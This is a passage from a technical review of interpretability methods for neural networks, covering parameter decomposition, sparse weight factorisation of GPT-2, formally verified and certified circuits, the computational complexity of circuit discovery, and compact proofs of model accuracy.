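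Adversarial training still helps. Without it, an otherwise identical run had a much higher loss when the masks removed most of the unneeded parts. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) tested a modified version of the method without the losses for removing parts and for matching the original weights. Dropping these losses made the parts less suitable for editing but had no clear effect on another measure. The paper leaves open whether independently removable parts can be obtained, and whether they would help with anything besides editing.

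### Repeating the decomposition with different seeds

If a model has one correct set of parts, decompositions with different random seeds should find that same set. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the same model with five seeds. For each part in one run, they found the most similar part in another, using cosine similarity, and averaged these similarities. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles.

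| Items compared | Average best similarity |
|---|---|
| U lists | 0.48 |
| V lists | 0.52 |
| Whole parts | 0.28 |
| Whole parts before training | 0.01 |
| Transcoder features, trained on the final output | 0.35 to 0.44 |
| Transcoder features, trained on each layer's output | 0.61 to 0.81 |

The similarity of two whole parts is the product of the similarities of their U and V lists, so it is lower than either. For example, similarities of 0.5 for U and 0.56 for V give 0.28. Grouping parts into larger components raised the average similarity only to 0.32.

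The runs agree far more than chance would predict, but they don't find the same parts. Some parts may be stable across runs while many others are not, which the average wouldn't show. Because all the runs decomposed the same file, differences between trained models can't explain the disagreement. It may come from imperfect training of the decompositions, or there may be several equally good decompositions, as in the four-unit network. Bushnaq and colleagues think there may be a whole space of optimal decompositions, and they consider mechanistic faithfulness more important than agreement across seeds. At present, though, an outsider can't use this method to identify a unique list of parts.

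### Sparse Weight Decomposition

In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) make the parts themselves sparse. They approximate each weight matrix W by a product of two matrices, A and B, that are mostly zeros. Column i of A and row i of B form one part, which reads from a few activations and writes to a few others.

A matrix with no zeros can have sparse factors. For example, a 4 × 4 matrix of ones has 16 non-zero entries, but it is the product of a column of four ones and a row of four ones, which have eight entries between them. For most trained matrices, a sparse product is only an approximation. The method looks for the factors that minimise

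average of ‖hW − hAB‖² over sample activations h

with at most K non-zero entries in A and B combined. Finding the best pair is NP-hard, so the program holds one factor fixed while it improves the other, keeps the allowed number of entries and then switches. A second version needs no sample text and minimises the difference between W and AB directly.

The minimum number of non-zero entries doesn't always determine the factors, as the earlier example of two smallest networks shows.

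For one MLP matrix in GPT-2, the method needed a few thousand tokens to produce a close replacement, compared with about a million for the trained alternatives. Yan and colleagues also replaced single matrices in larger models, including Qwen3.5-27B. At equal prediction loss, their circuits generally needed fewer connections than those from transcoders or a modified version of the adversarial decomposition. The modified version was trained on the output of the replaced matrix because the original was not accurate enough for a matched comparison.

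They then replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 at once and compared the result with a model they had trained with sparse weights from the start.

| Model | Tokens used | Non-zero weights | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse factors | 4.2 million | 26.77 million | 3.90 |
| Sparse factors after fine-tuning | 20.6 million | 26.77 million | 3.44 |
| Sparse training from the start | 2,884 million | 26.77 million | 3.45 |

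The fine-tuning changed only non-zero entries. It needed less than 1% of the tokens, but this comparison excludes the text OpenAI used to train GPT-2. The two models had circuits of similar size on two tasks. On the other two, ablating the sparse-trained model's circuits hardly reduced its performance or even improved it, perhaps because the model had not learned those tasks well.

Two exact, dense factorisations of a GPT-2 matrix gave circuits with more connections than the sparse factors did. This suggests that sparsity, not just splitting the matrix, reduces the number of connections, although counting connections favours sparse units by construction.

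To find a circuit, the program ranks the units by their estimated effect on a task and keeps the top k. For a GPT-2 replacement with 9,208 units, a given ranking allows only 9,209 circuits, or about 13 bits of choice. Searching over every mask would give many more chances of finding an unfaithful pruned circuit. But the tests measure how well a circuit reproduces the replacement model's performance, which may differ from the original's. The units can also interact through the non-linear functions, and Yan and colleagues warn against treating each unit as independent or as having a single meaning.

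### Compared with sparse training

| | Weight-sparse training | Adversarial decomposition | Sparse Weight Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model described | A new sparse model | The existing dense model | A sparse approximation of the existing model |
| Match to the existing weights | None | Exact with the remainder | Approximate |
| Main choices that shape the result | Number of non-zero weights, training data | Five losses, the importance network | Number of non-zero entries, sample text |
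| Exact guarantee | Zero weights are unused on every input | The parts and remainder add up to the original weights | Zero entries are unused in the replacement |

The adversarial method stays closest to an existing model, because its parts are pieces of that model's weights. In Sparse Weight Decomposition, A and B can differ considerably from the original. With 75% fewer non-zero entries in one GPT-2 matrix, the version without sample text left an error equal to 37% of the matrix's overall size (its Frobenius norm). Using sample text raised the error to 42% but gave better predictions, so a closer match to the weights does not always mean a closer match to the model's behaviour. Fine-tuning makes the replacement a less faithful description of the original, because it trains for better predictions rather than agreement with GPT-2.

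All three results depend on what the experimenter chose to optimise. In a sparse model, that choice affects which weights become zero, but anyone can check the zeros in the file once training ends. The same is true of the zeros in A and B, though these describe only the replacement. Importance values can't be checked this way, because they are a second network's predictions about the first.

The methods have also been applied to models of different sizes. The adversarial decomposition covers all the attention and MLP matrices of one model with 67 million parameters. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes this model as 10 to 1,000 times smaller than the Gemma 2 models, which already have open collections of sparse autoencoders. In a forum announcement, Bushnaq and colleagues described parameter decomposition as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". Sparse Weight Decomposition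 has replaced one matrix at a time in a model with 27 billion parameters, but the model it fully replaced was the smallest GPT-2.

An outsider can disprove a claim that the model doesn't need certain parts for a given text by finding one permitted mask that changes the output. Testing many masks without finding such a mask doesn't prove the claim, just as testing many inputs doesn't prove that a weight is unused. A certificate would have to show that no permitted mask changes the output, and the results after 160 adversarial steps show that this model's importance values would not meet that standard.

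## Circuits certified by formal verification

Hadad and colleagues have certified that circuits in small image networks match the full network, within a tolerance, on every input in a region. The circuits found in sparse transformers by Gao and colleagues and by Drori have no such guarantee, because they were compared with the full network only on sampled prompts.

### How a verifier covers a whole region

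Like the SAT solvers for binarised networks, a verifier either finds an input in the region that breaks a stated condition or proves that none exists. It can do this without testing inputs one by one, as in the four-unit network. Suppose x ranges from −1 to 1, and the claim is that h1 alone matches the full network to within 0.1. The two outputs differ by h2 − h4 + 5·h3. Because x − 2 is at most −1, h3 is always 0, so the difference is h2 − h4.

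| Method | Reasoning | Bounds on h2 − h4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges | Each unit lies between 0 and 1 | −1 to 1 |
| Straight lines | ReLU(x) lies between x/2 and (x + 1)/2 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| Splitting at x = 0 | Both units are 0 on one side and x on the other | 0 |

All three bounds are valid, but only splitting proves the claim. However, splitting may double the number of cases for each undecided unit, meaning one whose sum could be positive or negative within the region, so thirty such units give up to about a billion cases. Modern verifiers therefore start with straight-line bounds and split only where those bounds are too loose.

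Hadad and colleagues use α,β-CROWN, which they describe as the leading program of this type. In most experiments they limit each query to 45 seconds of splitting, and a query that runs out of time remains unanswered. They report that verifiers now routinely handle moderately large image networks, but that transformers remain a major challenge.

### Running the network and the circuit together

A verifier normally examines one network, whereas a claim about a circuit concerns two. Hadad and colleagues solve this with a paired ("siamese") encoding. It places a copy of the circuit beside the full network, feeds both the same input and returns both outputs. The verifier then treats the pair as one large network and bounds the gap between its outputs. A circuit is input-robust if:

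|f_C(z) − f_G(z)| ≤ δ for every z within ε of a reference input

Here f_G is the full network and f_C is the circuit. In the experiments on input robustness, the removed parts are fixed at zero. For classifiers, the comparison usually covers only the score of the correct label. The limit ε applies to each pixel separately.

Patching robustness keeps the circuit's input x fixed and lets the removed parts take any values they would have when the full network processes another input z from the region. The encoding sends x to the circuit and z to the full network, then copies the full network's activations into the removed parts. An experimenter therefore doesn't have to choose between zero and mean ablation.

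All the removed parts must take their values from the same z, which makes the test easier to pass. In the four-unit network, with x and z between 0 and 1, keeping only h1 gives x + z − z = x, so h1 passes. If h2 and h4 could take values from different inputs, the output could be anywhere from x − 1 to x + 1, so h1 would fail.

### Four kinds of minimal circuit

A certified circuit may contain parts it doesn't need. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four kinds of minimality, using a network with six parts and two inputs, x1 and x2, that are each 0 or 1:

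v1 = x2

v2 = v3 = x1

v4 = v5 = x1 ⊕ x2

v6 = x2 ⊕ x2 = 0

⊕ means XOR, which the network also uses to combine the six parts. Equal values cancel in pairs, so the output is x2. A circuit passes if its parts combine to give x2 for every input, and 16 of the 64 possible circuits pass.

| Kind | Requirement, besides passing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular part makes it fail | All six parts |
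| Locally minimal | Removing any single part makes it fail | v1, v2 and v3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any part or group of parts makes it fail | v2 and v4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No passing circuit has fewer parts | v1 |

The circuit of v1, v2 and v3 is not subset-minimal, because removing v2 and v3 together leaves v1, which passes. Hadad and colleagues give the circuit of v1 to v5 as their example of a quasi-minimal circuit. That circuit is also locally minimal, because removing any one of its five parts changes the output, so the circuit of all six parts is a clearer example of quasi-minimality.

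A common search starts with the full network and tries to remove each part in turn. Whatever order it uses, it removes only v6 from this network, because no other part can be removed on its own. This leaves five parts when one would be enough. Repeating the pass until nothing changes, as in the earlier procedure for deleting unused weights, guarantees a locally minimal circuit, but here it still leaves the same five parts.

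Quasi-minimality takes much less computation to achieve. The program puts the parts in a fixed order and uses binary search to find a k where the circuit passes with the first k parts removed but fails if the next part is removed too. With 72 parts, this takes at most seven queries. The search shows that the resulting circuit needs one of its parts, but many of the others may be unnecessary.

### When removing one part at a time is enough

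A test is monotonic if adding parts to a passing circuit never makes it fail. The XOR test is not monotonic, because v1 passes on its own but fails when v2 is added.

With a monotonic test, a single pass through the parts always ends at a subset-minimal circuit. Suppose the final circuit contained a smaller passing circuit, and let p be a part of the final circuit that the smaller one lacks. When the program tested removing p, the remaining parts included the whole smaller circuit, so by monotonicity they would have passed and the program would have removed p.

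Hadad and colleagues give conditions under which their test is monotonic. The test must require both input robustness and patching robustness, and the region that supplies the patched values must include the input region. Also, if one group of parts can take certain values on one input and another group can take certain values on a second input, some single input must produce both sets of values.

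That last condition is hard to meet. The four-unit network fails it because h2 and h4 are always equal. In that network, h1 alone passes the patching test, but h1 and h2 together give 2x − z and fail, so the test is not monotonic. The condition also fails in any network with two hidden layers if the second layer's activations vary within the region. The first layer's activations determine the second's, so no input can combine the first layer's values from one image with different second-layer values from another.

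A test may still be monotonic when the condition fails, because the theorem doesn't show that the condition is necessary. But Hadad and colleagues do not report checking the condition or monotonicity in the networks they tested, so the guarantee of subset-minimality may not apply to the circuits they found.

### Smallest circuits and blocking sets

Under a monotonic test, a blocking set is a group of parts whose removal makes the full network fail. Suppose a network has parts a, b and c, and a circuit passes if it contains a, or both b and c. Removing a and b leaves only c, which fails, and removing a and c leaves only b, which also fails, so both pairs are blocking sets.

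Every passing circuit must contain at least one part from each blocking set. Hadad and colleagues prove that the smallest group of parts that meets this condition is a smallest passing circuit. Removing parts one at a time can miss it. For example, suppose part *a* passes alone, while *b* and *c* pass only together. The smallest passing circuit is *a*, but a program that tries removing *a* first will delete it and then have to keep both *b* and *c*. The resulting circuit is subset-minimal but twice the necessary size.

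The algorithm lists blocking sets in order of size and uses a solver to find the smallest group of parts that includes at least one from each set. If that group passes the test, no passing circuit is smaller. If it fails, its size is still a lower bound, and the algorithm looks for larger blocking sets. Finding the smallest group is NP-complete, though modern solvers can often find it.

A smallest circuit need not be unique, as h1 and h2 show in the four-unit network under zero ablation. A proof of minimum size rules out smaller passing circuits, but not others of the same size. To establish uniqueness, an outsider would have to rule those out too. Méloux and colleagues found many passing circuits when they enumerated them in small networks, which suggests that this would often fail.

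### What the experiments certified

Hadad and colleagues tested four networks, one each for handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), German traffic signs (GTSRB) and runway images used to guide a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet). The circuits consist of neurons in the MNIST network and convolutional filters in the others.

The experiment compared two versions of the search that removes parts one at a time. One tests each removal only on the reference images, and the other certifies each removal across the whole region around those images. A verifier then checked the finished circuits.

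| Dataset | Parts in the network | Sampled circuits: average size | Sampled circuits: robust | Certified circuits: average size | Certified circuits: average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 34 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| GTSRB | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The certified circuits were all robust, as the method requires, and only slightly larger than the others. Sampling took about 0.3 seconds or less on average.

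The comparison somewhat understates how well sampling can work, because each sampled circuit had to match the network on only three images. Testing slightly altered copies of those images too would probably have excluded some of the fragile circuits, but it wouldn't have proved anything about the rest of the region.

The results also depend on what counts as agreement. On MNIST, when the circuit only had to keep the correct label ahead of its closest rival by half the original margin, 73% of the sampled circuits were robust. The sampled circuits averaged 5.2 neurons, compared with 12.0 for the certified ones. When no score could change by more than 4, only 6% of the sampled circuits were robust, and both types used most of the network.

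Larger regions also need larger circuits, and a circuit that includes nearly the whole network explains little, even with a strong guarantee. On MNIST, the certified circuits grew from 14.5 of the 34 neurons on average at ε = 0.005 to 28.8 at ε = 0.05. On TaxiNet, raising ε from 0.005 to 0.01 increased the average to 7.9 of the 8 filters.

For patching robustness, Hadad and colleagues compared certified circuits with ones found by zero or mean ablation. Only 33% to 63% of the uncertified circuits passed, depending on the dataset and method. These percentages exclude circuits whose final check timed out, which happened in 31% of cases for CIFAR-10 and at most 12% for the other datasets. In the input-robustness tests, 1% to 5% timed out. Certified circuits were about the same size as uncertified ones and took between 3 and 90 minutes to find.

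To study minimality, the researchers searched for blocking sets of up to three neurons in the MNIST network, one image at a time. Each image required thousands of queries, which they spread across 14 parallel processes. In some runs, the circuit found by removing neurons one at a time matched the lower bound on circuit size, so no smaller circuit exists if the test is monotonic.

The certificates don't identify which parameters the network uses. They allow a tolerance, so parts outside the circuit may still affect the output. The circuit may also include unnecessary parts, because the search must keep any part whose removal the verifier can't certify before it runs out of time. In the CIFAR-10 network, the search also leaves the two fully connected layers untouched. These contain about 206,000 parameters, more than 20 times as many as the convolutional layers.

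### Certifying the choice of examples

A different guarantee concerns the examples used to find a circuit. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, test whether each part would remain in the circuit if someone added, removed or replaced a few of them. In their standard setting for images, the method works as follows:

1. The program deletes each example with a probability of 60% and runs an existing circuit search on those that remain.
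2. It repeats this 1,000 times with different random deletions.
3. It certifies a part as in the circuit if the search selects it with a probability above 95%, and as out if that probability is below 5%. It allows for sampling error in these estimates, and leaves undecided parts out of the circuit.

If p is the probability of deletion and τ the threshold, the guarantee covers this many changes to the examples, rounded down:

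r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p

With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the formula gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers one change. A changed example can affect only the 40% of runs in which it survives deletion, so a part selected in more than 95% of runs would still appear in more than 55%, a majority.

The formula doesn't guarantee the stronger result that Anani and colleagues state, that the part's certified status cannot change. If the search always selected a part except when a certain new example was present, adding that example would lower the part's share to 60%. The part would keep its majority, but the program would no longer certify it. All the guarantees hold with 99.9% confidence rather than certainty, because the program estimates the probabilities from 1,000 runs.

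The method needs no verifier, so it works on larger models. Reusing calculations kept its running time to about 2.4 times that of a single search. On three GPT-2 tasks, the certified circuits had 38% to 75% fewer edges than the ordinary ones, and both had perfect accuracy.

The image results show that a circuit can be stable without being faithful to the network. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, the full network was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%, so the circuits don't reproduce the network's behaviour. Anani and colleagues regard the higher score as evidence that the circuits capture the concept better, but they ran each circuit only on images of its own class, so a circuit that gave every image that label would score 100%.

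### Why finding the smallest circuit is hard

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) prove that many circuit searches are hard in principle. They study networks made only of layers of neurons, treat each neuron as a part, and require a circuit to match the full network's output exactly. Their results differ depending on whether the circuit must work on one given input or on all inputs.

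| Question | One given input | All inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient circuit of at most u neurons? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many such circuits are there? | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Can removing at most u neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Is the output unchanged by removing any k or fewer neurons from a given group? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| What is one quasi-minimal circuit? | Polynomial time | Open |

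Running a proposed circuit once is enough to check it on one input, but checking it on all inputs is a hard verification problem. Finding a small circuit that works on every input therefore belongs to Σ₂ᵖ, a class that contains NP and is probably larger. #P is the class of counting problems that corresponds to NP, and coNP covers questions for which a single counterexample proves the answer is no.

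Finding a near-minimum circuit is also hard. Under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or one arbitrarily close to the smallest in percentage terms. Allowing the algorithm to fail occasionally doesn't make the problem tractable.

Adolfi and colleagues also asked whether the search would be manageable if one particular feature were small. For sufficient circuits, they ruled this out for the network's depth, its numbers of inputs and outputs, its largest weight and bias, and the size of the circuit. Quantisation typically stores weights as small whole numbers, but the result for weights shows that limiting their size is not enough to make every search easy. They did not study the share of weights that are zero.

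One exception is useful to an outsider who suspects a small group of neurons. The computation needed to test whether they can be removed in every combination grows quickly only with the size of the group. Testing 12 neurons on one input takes at most 4,096 runs.

These results rule out a fast method that works for every network (assuming P and NP differ), but a particular trained network may have a structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think the experimental evidence so far is against it. The NP-complete problems can also be translated for SAT solvers, which often work well in practice.

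The results also help explain why fast searches can appear to succeed. A search that removes one component at a time runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to find the smallest circuit in general. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that it often finds quasi-minimal circuits, which can look minimal but contain many unnecessary neurons.

### Proving accuracy from an explanation

An older approach uses an explanation of a network to prove how accurate the whole network is. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The transformers had one attention head and no MLP layer, and averaged 99.92% accuracy.

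The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next lower number, then copies what it attends to. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so a computer can prove the model's exact accuracy by running it on all of them. Gross and colleagues looked for shorter proofs based on the head's behaviour.

Each proof consists of a program that calculates a lower bound on the model's accuracy from its weights, and a mathematical argument that this bound never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The program uses the worst possible value for anything the explanation leaves out.

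| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check the model's three paths separately | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The three paths calculate attention, copy the attended numbers and connect the input directly to the output. Checking them separately takes about four million times fewer operations than running every input and weakens the bound only slightly. Shorter proofs weaken it much more. In one, a cruder method of bounding the leftover terms lowered the proven accuracy from 63% to 0.0003%.

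Gross and colleagues call this problem compounding structureless errors. The leftover terms may be small and mostly cancel in practice, but a proof that doesn't describe how they combine has to bound the worst case. The idle parts in Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition cause a similar problem when an adversary chooses which ones to remove.

Unlike testing a circuit on examples, these proofs cover every possible input, and a poor explanation gives a weak bound rather than a false one. However, Gross and colleagues chose inputs of four numbers because that was the longest length they could check by brute force, and their model has no MLP layer to add further errors. *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2025), a later paper co-written by Gross, concerns networks that learn operations from abstract algebra.

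### Whether sparsity or quantisation makes certification cheaper

Sparse weights could help a verifier by leaving fewer units undecided. If every pixel can change by up to ε, the total entering a first-layer unit can change by at most ε times the sum of its weights' absolute values. The table shows this limit for a unit with 784 inputs and ε = 0.01.

| Non-zero weights | Size of each | Largest change in the sum |
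|---|---|---|
| 784 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| 78 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 78 | 0.5 | 0.39 |

If the sum is 0.2 on the original image, the unit is undecided in the first and last rows but certain to stay positive in the middle row. Zeros therefore help only if the remaining weights don't grow to compensate. A sparse network may also be wider, which gives the verifier more units to consider.

The best evidence that sparsity can speed up verification comes from Jia and Rinard's binarised networks, which were far faster to verify when more of the zeros were in the convolutional layers. But Jia and Rinard checked whether a label could change, not whether a circuit matched its network.

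If only the weights are quantised, a ReLU network is still piecewise linear, and a verifier has to handle the same undecided units. Rounding the activations makes them jump between values, which linear bounds approximate poorly. For binarised networks, the Boolean formula that Narodytska and colleagues proposed for comparing two networks could replace the paired encoding, with the circuit as the second network.

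None of these studies certified a circuit in a weight-sparse transformer. Hadad and colleagues used small image networks, and Anani and colleagues used ordinary dense models. Anani and colleagues' method only has to rerun a circuit search on different examples, so it could be applied to the search that Gao and colleagues use. This would show whether the circuit depends on a few prompts, but not whether it matches the model.

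Verifying even a small circuit involves the full network, because the paired encoding contains both. A verifier would have to bound every layer of Gao and colleagues' sparse transformer to certify the string-closing circuit. That includes attention and normalisation, which multiply or divide activations by numbers that also depend on the input.

Text sometimes allows a simpler check than formal verification, because a prompt template has a finite number of versions. Gao and colleagues' vocabulary has 2,048 tokens, so a template with two variable tokens has about 4.2 million versions. Running the model and the circuit on all of them would give an exact result for that template without a verifier. A template with five variable tokens has about 3.6 × 10¹⁶ versions, far too many to run.
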